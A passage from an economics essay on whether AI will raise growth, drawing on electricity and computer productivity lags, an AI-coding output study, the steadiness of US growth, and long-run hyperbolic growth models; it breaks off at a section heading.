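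Factory layout was part of the reason. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through belts running at the same speed, so owners stacked several floors of machines around it. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor still had the same awkward building and saved fairly little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and switch them off individually. But this often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon one that still worked.

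*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. The jump came about 40 years after the first power stations. If manufacturing was about a quarter of the economy, 4 extra points of growth there would add about 1 point a year to overall TFP growth. That would be more than steam ever contributed, but electricity probably did not cause all of it, since mass production and the motor industry also expanded in those years.

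Evidence from other countries gives another reason to doubt that electricity caused the whole jump. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the US, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity bonus from it. If electric motors were enough to produce a boom like that of the 1920s, we would expect similar booms elsewhere.

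*Powering Up Productivity* challenges the story of a long delay more directly. It uses county-level data on American industries from 1890 to 1940 to compare energy-intensive industries with others, and places near early hydroelectric plants with places further away. It finds that electricity brought "rapid and long-lasting" gains in labour productivity, and that firms also quickly invested in equipment and reorganised their work.

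These results may be compatible with David's. Perhaps factories benefited soon after they got cheap electricity, but most got it late, so national productivity rose late too. That would make claims about AI easier to test, because early adopters should show gains long before the whole economy does.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists call this the Solow paradox. Electronic computers were about 40 years old by then, and microprocessors, which put a computer's processor on a single chip, were 16. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, so the delay was about 50 years counting from the electronic computer, or about 25 counting from the microprocessor.

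Crafts reproduces growth accounts that the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel produced for US businesses outside farming. The figures are in percentage points a year, and information technology (IT) includes computers, software and telecommunications equipment.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| From more IT capital per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
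| From TFP growth in making IT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Total from IT | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |

The Solow paradox looks less puzzling in these accounts. IT already accounted for half of labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, but total growth was low because everything else contributed little. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers sooner.

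IT's 0.68 points in the first period were also well above steam's peak of 0.38. The comparison slightly favours computers, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality while Crafts counted horsepower. He estimates that the quality adjustment raises the IT figure by a little under 0.2 points, so IT would still be ahead without it.

Between the first half of the 1990s and 1996–2001, labour productivity growth rose by 0.89 percentage points and IT's contribution to it rose by 0.92. Growth accounting therefore attributes the entire acceleration to IT. But it can't show how fast the economy would have grown without computers, since firms would have spent at least some of the money on other equipment.

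The boom ended after about a decade. Growth in output per hour then fell by more than half, in the slowdown that some people blamed on mismeasurement. Few had expected this at the height of the boom. According to an opinion article in the Gulf Times, John Chambers, head of the network equipment company Cisco, predicted in 2000 that IT would let the US economy grow by 5 percent a year for the foreseeable future.

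### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how national accounts treat investment. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to train staff, rewrite procedures and redesign products. The benefits of this work last for years, but the accounts mostly don't count it as investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that measured productivity is therefore too low at first, because the accounts include the hours spent on this work but not what those hours produce. Later, the work helps firms sell more. The accounts count the extra sales as output but don't count the earlier work as one of the inputs, so measured productivity grows too fast. They call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the dip and recovery.

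In words, with everything as a percentage of output:

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − increase in unrecorded investment + contribution of unrecorded capital

Unrecorded capital is the stock of procedures, skills and designs that firms have built up. Its contribution is the extra output that additions to this stock make possible.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the firm around a new technology. Each year of reorganisation costs the firm $1 million in lost goods and creates an asset worth $1 million. Each asset adds $200,000 a year to the firm's output, starting the year after it is created. The firm's hours worked and recorded capital never change.

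| Year | Workers reorganising | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Measured TFP growth | True TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10.0 million | $0 | – | – |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0 million | $1 million | −10.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | $9.2 million | $1 million | 2.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | $10.4 million | $0 | 13.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | $10.4 million | $0 | 0% | 0% |

In year 3, the ten workers go back to making goods. Unrecorded investment falls by $1 million, which adds 10.9 points to measured growth, and the second year's reorganisation adds the other 2.2. The firm made an ordinary investment with a 20 percent return and its true TFP never changed, but anyone who saw only the official figures would think that the technology had failed in year 1 and produced a boom in year 3. Any real improvement in efficiency would be in addition to these effects.

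The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth, because unrecorded investment lowers measured growth only when it is increasing. To hide one percentage point of growth a year, this investment has to rise each year by an amount equal to 1 percent of output. After five years it would be 5 percent of output higher than at the start, roughly equivalent to one worker in twenty doing nothing but reorganisation. That is possible during a major change in technology, but it would be easy to notice inside firms, and the increase can't continue for decades.

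### AI and software output

Software development is probably the best place to look for AI's effect on output so far, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to help determine when each developer began using AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many developers in the adopter's own year might have been using AI privately.

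They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes to a program, by about 40 percent. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases, or finished versions of a program, by 30 percent. The gains from the second generation shrank at each stage on the way to a product. Lines of code rose by 741 percent, proposals to merge finished changes by 65 percent, and releases by 20 percent.

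Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links. People still have to review the code and manage the releases, so writing code faster mostly makes more work for them. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. This estimate comes from direct evidence on AI and is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for tasks in the whole economy.

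Even the figure for releases may overstate the gain to users. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and at SourceForge, an older download site. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 everywhere except SourceForge, where it has hardly changed. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps don't attract even a modest audience. The apps may not be very good, or people may need more time to discover them. Only the second explanation is a delay, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

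The study has other limits. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and they may have done so when they were about to be busy anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same test on coding tools without AI. They couldn't measure software quality directly, and they had no data on programs that companies write for their own use, which is a large omission. Other evidence is mixed too. A 2025 randomised trial they cite found that AI agents made experienced developers 19 percent less productive.

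Widespread use of AI also doesn't guarantee a productivity gain. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study by Daniotti and colleagues, which found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code and experienced programmers for 27 percent, but the experienced group accounted for the entire gain.

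Even if all software output had risen as much as releases, the effect on GDP would be small. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP by Jones and Tonetti's estimate, so 30 percent more of it would add about 0.6 percent to GDP, or 0.15 percentage points a year over four years. This calculation leaves out whatever other industries gain from having more software. It also counts every release as equally valuable, which overstates the effect because many of the new apps have few users.

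Ordinary fluctuations in national productivity growth would hide an effect of this size. Oliner and Sichel could trace the boom of the 1990s to IT because the accounts recorded spending on computers and software separately. Nobody can do this as well for AI until statistical offices produce something like the satellite accounts that Korinek and McKelvey propose.

### What would count against the delay explanation

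AI's supporters can use the possibility of a long delay to explain almost any absence of effect. If AI hasn't visibly raised output after ten years, they can point to electricity, and after fifty they can point to steam. They can also choose when to start counting, as with computers. Moreover, economists study steam, electricity and computers because they turned out to matter, and nobody calculates the delay for a technology that never mattered. These cases therefore show that an important technology can take decades to affect GDP, but not that a technology with no effect so far is likely to have one later.

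The Gulf Times article argues that AI may never show up in growth figures, partly because a lot of work is a contest that somebody has to lose. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to find every precedent, neither gains a lasting advantage and GDP doesn't rise. The article also argues that many of AI's benefits will hardly count in GDP because they will be almost free. It adds that no digital technology so far has measurably changed medium-term growth, which is hard to reconcile with the American figures for 1996–2001. But its main argument fits a lack of visible growth just as well as the delay explanation does. Choosing between them requires looking at the supposed causes of the delay.

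Slow adoption is the easiest cause of the delay to check, given a good measure of adoption. David measured electric motors' share of all the power that factories used, whereas surveys of AI adoption usually just count the firms that use it, however little. The closest equivalent to David's figure would be the share of working time or tasks that AI has taken over. If that share became large across most of the economy and output still didn't respond within a few years, slow adoption would no longer be a good explanation. People who say that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did should also expect a much shorter delay, and they can't cite electricity's 40 years if output doesn't respond by then.

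The firms that adopt AI first provide an earlier test. If reorganisation causes the delay, firms that rebuilt their work around AI several years ago should now be pulling ahead of similar firms that didn't, much as American industries near early hydroelectric plants seem to have done. If they have no such lead, that would be strong evidence against the delay explanation, even if most other firms had hardly started reorganising. The J-curve also implies that measured productivity will recover and then grow unusually fast once firms stop increasing their spending on reorganisation. If that spending levels off and productivity doesn't recover, much of the money was probably wasted.

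In software, releases and use should start to catch up with commits as teams find faster ways to review code and users discover the new programs. If developers are still writing several times as much code as before in a few years but people use no more software, the cause is more likely a lasting weak link or a lack of demand than a delay.

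## Steady growth since the nineteenth century

US GDP per person has grown fairly steadily since 1870, although one might expect growth to have come in waves because steam, electricity and computers each took decades to affect output. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts GDP per person at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, both in 2009 dollars. This is almost a 17-fold increase, or about 2 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, the graph is close to a straight line because the growth rate was nearly constant.

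Economists have long treated this steadiness as something a theory of growth must explain. Nicholas Kaldor's 1961 list of facts about growth begins with labour productivity growing at a sustained rate (Jones and Romer, 2010). Economists built the main growth theories to fit this fact, so the steady growth in their models isn't independent evidence that growth will stay steady.

### How steady the American record is

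Jones gives average growth rates for several long, overlapping periods. The first three rows of this table follow from those averages by subtraction, and the last two are his own figures.

| Period | Growth in GDP per person, per year | Difference from 1870–2007 average, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1900 | 1.7% | −0.3 |
| 1900–1929 | 1.8% | −0.2 |
| 1929–1950 | 2.4% | +0.4 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5% | +0.5 |
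| 1973–2007 | 1.9% | −0.1 |

Growth in GDP per person stayed within about half a percentage point of 2 percent over periods of 20 to 35 years. Growth over single decades varied far more. GDP per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years of the Great Depression and only passed its 1929 level around 1939, so growth over that decade averaged about zero. Growth from 1939 to 1950 must have been more than 4 percent a year to produce the 1929–1950 average. Growth has varied less since the war, though it still fell from 2.55 percent a year in 1995–2001 to 1.72 percent in 2001–2007.

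The graph makes such differences look small. An extra half a percentage point of annual growth for 20 years makes people about 10 percent richer, but that is only about 3 percent of the height of a logarithmic graph covering a 17-fold increase. *Longer-Run Trends and the U.S. Economy* (Cleveland Fed, 2023) gives an example in which 20 years of growth at 2.25 percent instead of 1.75 percent adds about $10,000 a year per person by the end.

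BEA's figures start in 1929, so for earlier years Jones uses later reconstructions by the economic historian Angus Maddison. In a newer version of the graph, he uses estimates by Barro and Ursúa for the years up to 1928 and gets much the same line. The figures for these 59 years are probably good enough to show that growth was near 2 percent, but they are weak evidence about whether it sped up or slowed down by a few tenths of a percentage point.

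Growth has also been slower since the mid-2000s. Jones (2023) reports in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that TFP in private business grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.6 percent from 2003 to 2022. In manufacturing, where economists trust the output figures most, TFP growth fell from 1.6 to 0.4 percent. According to the Cleveland Fed speech, US growth has averaged 2 percent but has declined over the long run.

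Other countries' growth has been much less steady. In Maddison's data, Western Europe and the US together grew by 1.24 percent a year from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. Japan's GDP per person grew by about 8 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, while it was adopting technology that richer countries already had, but has grown by only about 1 percent a year since 1990. Japan's boom shows that national accounts can record very fast growth when it happens across most of an economy, so the steadiness of the American figures can't just be a result of how statisticians calculate GDP. The US was the richest large economy for most of this time, so it had much less technology to copy, and its growth depended more on new inventions.

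### The argument from the straight line

People who expect gradual AI progress often argue roughly as follows:

1. US GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870.
2. Electricity, cars and computers all spread during this time.
3. If technology had advanced in sudden jumps, growth would have jumped too.
4. So technology advanced smoothly.
5. AI is another technology of this kind, so it will also advance smoothly.

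A more modest version is only about GDP: no past invention changed the long-run growth rate, so AI probably won't either. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an essay by Jones that comes close to this. Jones thinks AI will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he points out that computing power on people's desks has grown about 100 million-fold since the early 1970s without raising growth above its long-run rate. (The blog's author edits the journal that published the essay.)

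The first premise is true of growth averaged over a generation, but not over a decade. This matters because a jump in AI might happen within ten years, and average US growth over periods of that length has ranged from about zero to more than 4 percent.

The third premise is the weakest. A technology that eventually raises GDP by 10 percent is enormously valuable, but if it spreads over 40 years, it adds only about 0.24 percentage points to annual growth, even if the invention itself was sudden. Growth in 1950–1973 differed from the long-run average by twice that much. And as Wentworth argued, goods that become very cheap can lose their weight in GDP.

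Even a technology that contributes a lot to growth can leave the growth rate of GDP per person nearly unchanged if other sources of growth are weak. Information technology accounted for most of the growth in labour productivity in 1996–2001, yet GDP per person grew only about half a percentage point faster than usual.

The last premise assumes that AI will affect the economy in the same way as earlier technologies. Those technologies helped with research, but people still did most of it. If AI can replace researchers, it could speed up the development of new technology. Jones considers this possible but notes that earlier machines also automated parts of research. Bayesian Investor disagrees with him mainly about how general AI will be. Jones expects, based on past automation, that many tasks will be slow to automate, but this might not be true of a system that could learn almost any task.

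### Many industries at different stages

GDP may have grown steadily partly because it averages over many industries, even if each one grows in bursts. Suppose an economy has fifty industries that each account for 2 percent of spending. Every fifty years, each industry has one ten-year boom, in which its output grows by 10 percent a year. Its output doesn't grow in the other forty years.

If the booms start at random, an average of ten industries are booming at any time, and GDP grows by 10/50 × 10 percent, or 2 percent. In nearly four years out of five, between 7 and 13 industries are booming, so growth is between 1.4 and 2.6 percent. Average growth over several decades varies even less. It would therefore be wrong to infer from GDP that technology advanced smoothly in each industry.

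Averaging steadies growth only if the booms are mostly independent. If one invention started booms in ten more industries at once, growth would double to 4 percent. Averaging also can't explain why growth has stayed near 2 percent for so long, because it only cancels out random ups and downs. If booms gradually became rarer or smaller in every industry, average growth would still fall.

### More researchers and harder ideas

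Jones attributes the growth rate to the number of people looking for ideas. A computer helps one worker at a time, but any number of people can use the same idea, such as calculus or the design of a vaccine. Living standards therefore depend on the total number of ideas, which depends on how many people look for them.

If ideas also get harder to find, a simple version of the theory is:

growth rate of ideas = c × researchers / (stock of ideas)^β

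Here c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. To keep the growth rate constant, the number of researchers has to grow β times as fast as the stock of ideas.

Jones's favourite example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. This is growth of about 35 percent a year, and it held from the 1970s to the 2010s. Research effort grew by about 7 percent a year, doubling roughly every decade, so by the 2010s each doubling of chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. These growth rates imply a β of 7/35, or 0.2. Chip density grew steadily because rapidly growing research effort offset falling productivity per researcher.

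For the whole economy, Jones estimates where the 2 percent growth since the 1950s came from:

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More research per person | 0.7 |
| More education and skills | 0.5 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| More people in work | 0.2 |

Of the sources of this growth, only population growth could continue forever, and birth rates are falling. The share of GDP that the US invests in research, software and entertainment has risen from about 1 percent in the 1930s to more than 6 percent, and it can't keep rising indefinitely. Education levels have almost stopped rising. Jones concludes that growth could become much slower. He also suggests that a major new technology every few decades may have kept growth at 2 percent, and that AI could be the next to postpone a slowdown.

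According to this theory, steady growth is partly luck. In the equation, growth moves back towards its long-run rate because a burst of discoveries makes the next ones harder to find. But the long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and nothing in the theory keeps that number growing at a constant rate.

The recent slowdown offers some evidence for Jones's explanation. Research employment in the US grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2002 to 2014. In Japan, its growth slowed from 3.3 to 0.5 percent a year. Productivity growth slowed at about the same time, as the theory predicts. But this is only one episode, and new ideas should take some time to affect output.

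### New goods at a constant rate

Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, explains steady growth without a growing number of researchers. Older theories got steady growth by assuming that existing knowledge helps researchers by exactly the right amount. With slightly less help, growth would gradually fade. Horii argues that there is little evidence for such a precise coincidence, and that measured GDP growth can be constant under three looser conditions:

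- Firms keep introducing new goods, but the number per year doesn't need to grow.
- A good's quality-adjusted price falls compared with the prices of newer goods.
- People spend only a limited amount on very old goods.

Suppose, for example, that one new good appears every decade. It costs $10 in its first decade, $6 in the second and $5 after that. People buy one unit in the first decade and two units in each of the next two decades, when demand is saturated. Then a newer good replaces it. The newest good always costs $10 because we measure all prices relative to it.

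| Age of good | Price now | Bought this decade | Bought last decade | This decade's output at current prices | Last decade's output at current prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | $10 | 1 | 0 | $10 | $0 |
| 10 years | $6 | 2 | 1 | $12 | $6 |
| 20 years | $5 | 2 | 2 | $10 | $10 |
| 30 years | $5 | 0 | 2 | $0 | $10 |
| Total | | 5 | 5 | $32 | $26 |

People bought five units last decade and five this decade. But last decade's goods, which cost $32 at the time, would now cost only $26, and people spend the $6 they save on newer goods. Real GDP rises by 32/26 − 1, or 23 percent, which is about 2.1 percent a year. The next decade looks exactly the same, except that every good has moved down a row and a new one has appeared at the top. After a century, chained real GDP has grown eightfold, although people still buy five units per decade. (These figures use the later decade's prices, as Horii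 does in his own examples. Other index formulas can give a different rate, but it would also be constant.)

Horii's general formula for a steady state is essentially the same calculation in continuous time:

growth rate = total saving from price falls over a good's life / total spending on the good over its life

In the main version of his model, this becomes:

growth rate = β × (ψ − ε) / (1 − ε)

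Here β is how fast firms get better at making a brand-new good, ψ is how much past improvements help with further ones, and ε is the price elasticity of demand for cheap goods. This β is unrelated to the one in Jones's theory. In one of Horii's simulations, β is 4 percent, ψ is 0.9 and ε is 0.8, so the economy grows by 0.04 × 0.1 / 0.2, or 2 percent a year. Improvement in each good slows down as the good gets older.

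Horii argues that GDP can understate progress in such an economy. He asks how much extra money people would need at the old prices, with only the old goods on sale, to be as well off as they are now. Perhaps no sum would have been enough in 1800, because nobody could buy effective medicines at any price. But he also considers goods that replace older ones only because of fashion. In that case, advertising that draws people to newer goods can raise measured growth even if the new goods are no better.

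Horii shows that his mechanism could produce steady growth, but he doesn't estimate how much of actual US growth it explains. His theory also differs from Jones's, in which growth eventually stops once the number of researchers stops growing, because it allows a constant number of researchers to sustain growth indefinitely. The slowdown since the mid-2000s fits Jones's theory somewhat better, but Horii's could also account for it if prices began to fall more slowly over a typical good's life.

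### What faster invention would do to the line

The effect of AI on the growth rate depends on which explanation is right and on what AI speeds up. The table shows average growth in percent per year for four hypothetical changes.

| | Twice as many researchers | Researchers grow twice as fast | Twice as many new goods | Prices of new goods fall faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
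| First decade | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Second decade | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Third decade | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Fourth decade | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The two columns about researchers use Jones's equation, with income growing as fast as the stock of ideas, β equal to 2, and the number of researchers initially growing by 4 percent a year. If AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, research effort doubles once. Income growth jumps, then slowly falls back as ideas get harder to find. If AI instead makes the effective number of researchers grow by 8 percent a year from then on, income growth gradually rises towards 4 percent a year and does not fall back.

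The other columns continue the example of Horii's mechanism, with total spending fixed at $32 per decade. When two new goods appear every decade instead of one, people buy less of each. Growth rises for two decades while newer goods take up an unusually large share of spending, and then returns to its old rate because the number of old goods has also doubled. Horii finds the same pattern in his full model when research becomes 10 percent more productive. In the last column, each new good falls to $5 and then $4 instead of $6 and $5, and growth rises permanently.

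A permanent doubling of invention could therefore be hard to see in GDP. In Horii's case, growth averages about 2.5 percent over the first 30 years, the same as in 1950–1973. In Jones's theory, a one-time doubling of research effort gives 2.9 percent, which is higher than in any period in the US table above, so it would probably be noticeable after a few decades. If growth is steady because industries boom at different times, the trend won't change if AI only determines which ten industries boom next, but growth will depart from the trend within a few years if AI sets off booms in most industries at once.

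AI could also have a large effect while growth stays at exactly 2 percent. If research per person and education stopped rising, Jones's figures imply that growth would eventually fall to about 0.8 percent. AI could then add 1.2 percentage points to annual growth and keep it at 2 percent. To recognise this effect, we would need to know what growth would have been without AI, which the GDP trend doesn't show.

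### Why the record still counts as evidence

The straight line shows that no major invention in a century and a half moved US growth far from 2 percent for long. Slow adoption and bottlenecks may well be why, and they are likely to affect AI too. The line doesn't show that technology advanced smoothly, so it is better evidence about how quickly AI will raise GDP than about how quickly AI will improve.

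The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of separate cases. Jones's essay mentions nine inventions or groups of inventions, from electrification to the internet. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has failed to happen n times, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(n + 2). With nine cases, this gives 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. But vacuum tubes, transistors, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet are arguably all one case, electronics, which leaves five cases and gives 1 in 7. These numbers are only a rough starting point, because the calculation uses nothing specific to AI. The cases also start in 1870, after the Industrial Revolution had already raised the growth rate.

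Every earlier technology left people with a lot of work to do, so the record of steady growth becomes less relevant as AI becomes able to do more of what remains. In his 2026 essay, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he thinks this would require machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links. He can therefore accept the record since 1870 and still expect AI to raise growth above its trend eventually, though probably not soon.

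## Growth over the last ten thousand years

The straight-line trend since 1870 covers only about 150 years. Over the last ten thousand years, the world economy's growth rate has risen several hundredfold, and people who expect AI to speed up growth again often cite this longer record.

Nearly all of that record rests on two sets of estimates. Maddison, in *The World Economy*, estimated world GDP back to 1 CE, and the Maddison Project still updates his figures. J. Bradford De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, went back a million years. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note to the book *What We Owe the Future*, found no other attempts that came close to best practice. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, extended Maddison's figures back to the start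 of farming and beyond.

The table gives output in billions of 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. De Long published three versions of his series, so his columns show ranges. The growth rates are calculated from the output figures.

| Year | Roodman, from Maddison | Growth per year since previous row | De Long | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
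| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | – | 0.4–1.4 | – |
| 5000 BCE | 2.0 | 0.005% | 0.5–1.9 | 0.004–0.007% |
| 1000 BCE | 22 | 0.06% | 5.7–24 | 0.06% |
| 1 CE | 78 | 0.13% | 18.5–69 | 0.11–0.12% |
| 1000 | 120 | 0.04% | 30–131 | 0.04–0.06% |
| 1500 | 274 | 0.17% | 49–218 | 0.09–0.10% |
| 1700 | 397 | 0.19% | 100–370 | 0.27–0.38% |
| 1820 (De Long: 1800) | 741 | 0.52% | 175–650 | 0.56–0.59% |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 1.5% | 4,082–5,379 | 1.4–2.1% |
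| 2000 | 36,806 | 3.9% | 38,282–41,017 | 4.0–4.7% |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 3.7% | – | – |

At the growth rate of early farming, output would have taken about 15,000 years to double. The latest doubling took 19 years. But growth didn't accelerate steadily, and it was slower in the first thousand years CE than in the thousand years before.

De Long's versions differ by a factor of up to four in the early years, mostly because of one adjustment. He estimated that three quarters of today's spending goes on goods that didn't exist in 1800, so in his preferred version he multiplied total growth since then by four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and leaves earlier growth rates unchanged. Roodman left the adjustment out because the range of goods also widened before 1800, by an amount nobody can measure.

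### Where the premodern figures come from

The estimate of $22 billion for the world's output in 1000 BCE comes from multiplying a population of 50 million by an income of $444 per person. Nobody recorded output at the time, and the income figure is largely an assumption. Maddison put bare subsistence at $400 a year. Roodman used that figure for 10,000 BCE and assumed that income then rose slowly with population until it reached Maddison's estimate for 1 CE.

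De Long instead estimated earlier incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew one percentage point a year faster for every $1,165 of extra income per person, and he assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times. Roodman doubts that a relationship from the period when people were escaping subsistence also held when they were stuck at that level. By De Long's method, income per person rose from $404 to $494 between 1 CE and 1000, while in Maddison's later estimates it fell from $467 to $453.

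These disagreements about income have a limited effect on the series before 1500, because most of the growth in that period comes from population. In Roodman's figures, population grew 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, while income per person rose by 17 percent.

Both series take most of their early population figures from the same 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, so the narrow ranges for early growth in the table aren't evidence that the figures are accurate. De Long warned that agreement between population estimates doesn't make them correct. Roodman cites margins of error of 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for 1 CE and 25 percent for 1700, taken from a climate-modelling database. With a 75 percent margin, the population in 1 CE could have been anywhere from 42 to 294 million, and it could have grown by as little as half or as much as tenfold over the next 1,500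 years.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth, the growth rate is the same however large the economy gets. Writing y for output, y₀ for its starting level and t for time:

growth rate = s

y = y₀ × e^(st)

Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/s years. In hyperbolic growth, a larger economy grows faster:

growth rate = s × y^B, where B is above zero

y = (s × B × (T − t))^(−1/B)

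T is the date when output becomes infinite. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next three take 500, 250 and 125, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 2,000 years. If B is 0.55, each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the one before, and the total is about 3,150 years for the same first doubling. The time left until T at any moment is 1 / (B × current growth rate).

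AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that De Long's data fit a B between 0.5 and 0.75. Such curves have a bad reputation as forecasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. In 2019 the population was 7.6 billion and growing by about 1 percent a year.

### Kremer's loop

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a reason why population should have grown hyperbolically:

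1. More people have more ideas, as in Jones's theory.
2. Better technology gets more food from the same land.
3. More food keeps more people alive, so population grows until income per person is back near subsistence.
4. The larger population has still more ideas.

A simple version shows how this leads to a hyperbola. Suppose output is A × P^(2/3), where A is technology and P is population. The exponent is below one because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. If income per person always returns to a subsistence level m, then P = (A/m)³, and technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, so is the growth rate of population, and B is 1. Even if existing knowledge doesn't help people find new ideas, B is still two thirds.

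The third step describes most of history fairly well. In *WEEK 2* (DeLong, 2026), his notes for a course on economic history, DeLong still teaches that before 1500 better technology increased the population rather than improving people's lives.

The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. More output now mostly makes people richer and no longer brings more people to look for ideas. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. A popular blog post, Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), shows the world's doubling time heading for zero in the early twenty-first century.

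### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that the world economy went through a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, started from De Long's preferred series and combined each old mode x with the new mode y like this:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

A large a makes the switch between modes abrupt, and an a close to zero makes it gradual. In a revision from 2000, three modes fit best:

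| Mode | Output doubles every | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But the hyperbola has fewer parameters to adjust, so we would expect it to fit worse.

If the next growth mode outpaces industry by as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date of the change is much less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings of total output as hunting or farming did, the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings of each mode's own output gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson concluded that a change was likely within a century.

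He also tested his approach by fitting it to data up to 1900 and predicting growth in the twentieth century. Output actually grew 37-fold. An alternative version, which adds up four exponentials, predicted 35-fold growth, while the version in the table, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold. The 37-fold figure includes De Long's adjustment for new goods. Without that adjustment, output grew 19-fold, but the forecasts would have been different too.

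The preferred version has fit the data less well since then. Its formula gives growth of about 5.7 percent in 2020, with the old and new modes equal. Actual growth averaged 3.7 percent between 2000 and 2019, or perhaps 4.4 percent with an adjustment for new goods like De Long's.

### Roodman's model

Roodman kept the hyperbola but added chance. In rough form:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

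δ allows for the loss of capital and knowledge over time. The shocks accumulate, because a plague that delays an invention also makes the economy smaller, which slows its later growth. One fitted model therefore produces many possible histories, and Roodman could check how unusual the real one looks among them.

Roodman's preferred fit uses 35 data points from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and gives B as 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations starting from 2019 output, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the runs, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Other choices of data put the median year between 2041 and 2073. The result is also fairly robust to errors in the early figures. When Roodman scaled the oldest figures up or down by a factor of 2.7, and later ones by less, the median only moved to 2043 or 2050.

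Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He takes the result to mean that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and could either grow enormously or collapse. In one of his simulations, production used up natural resources, and the approaching explosion turned into a crash.

### Garfinkel's objection

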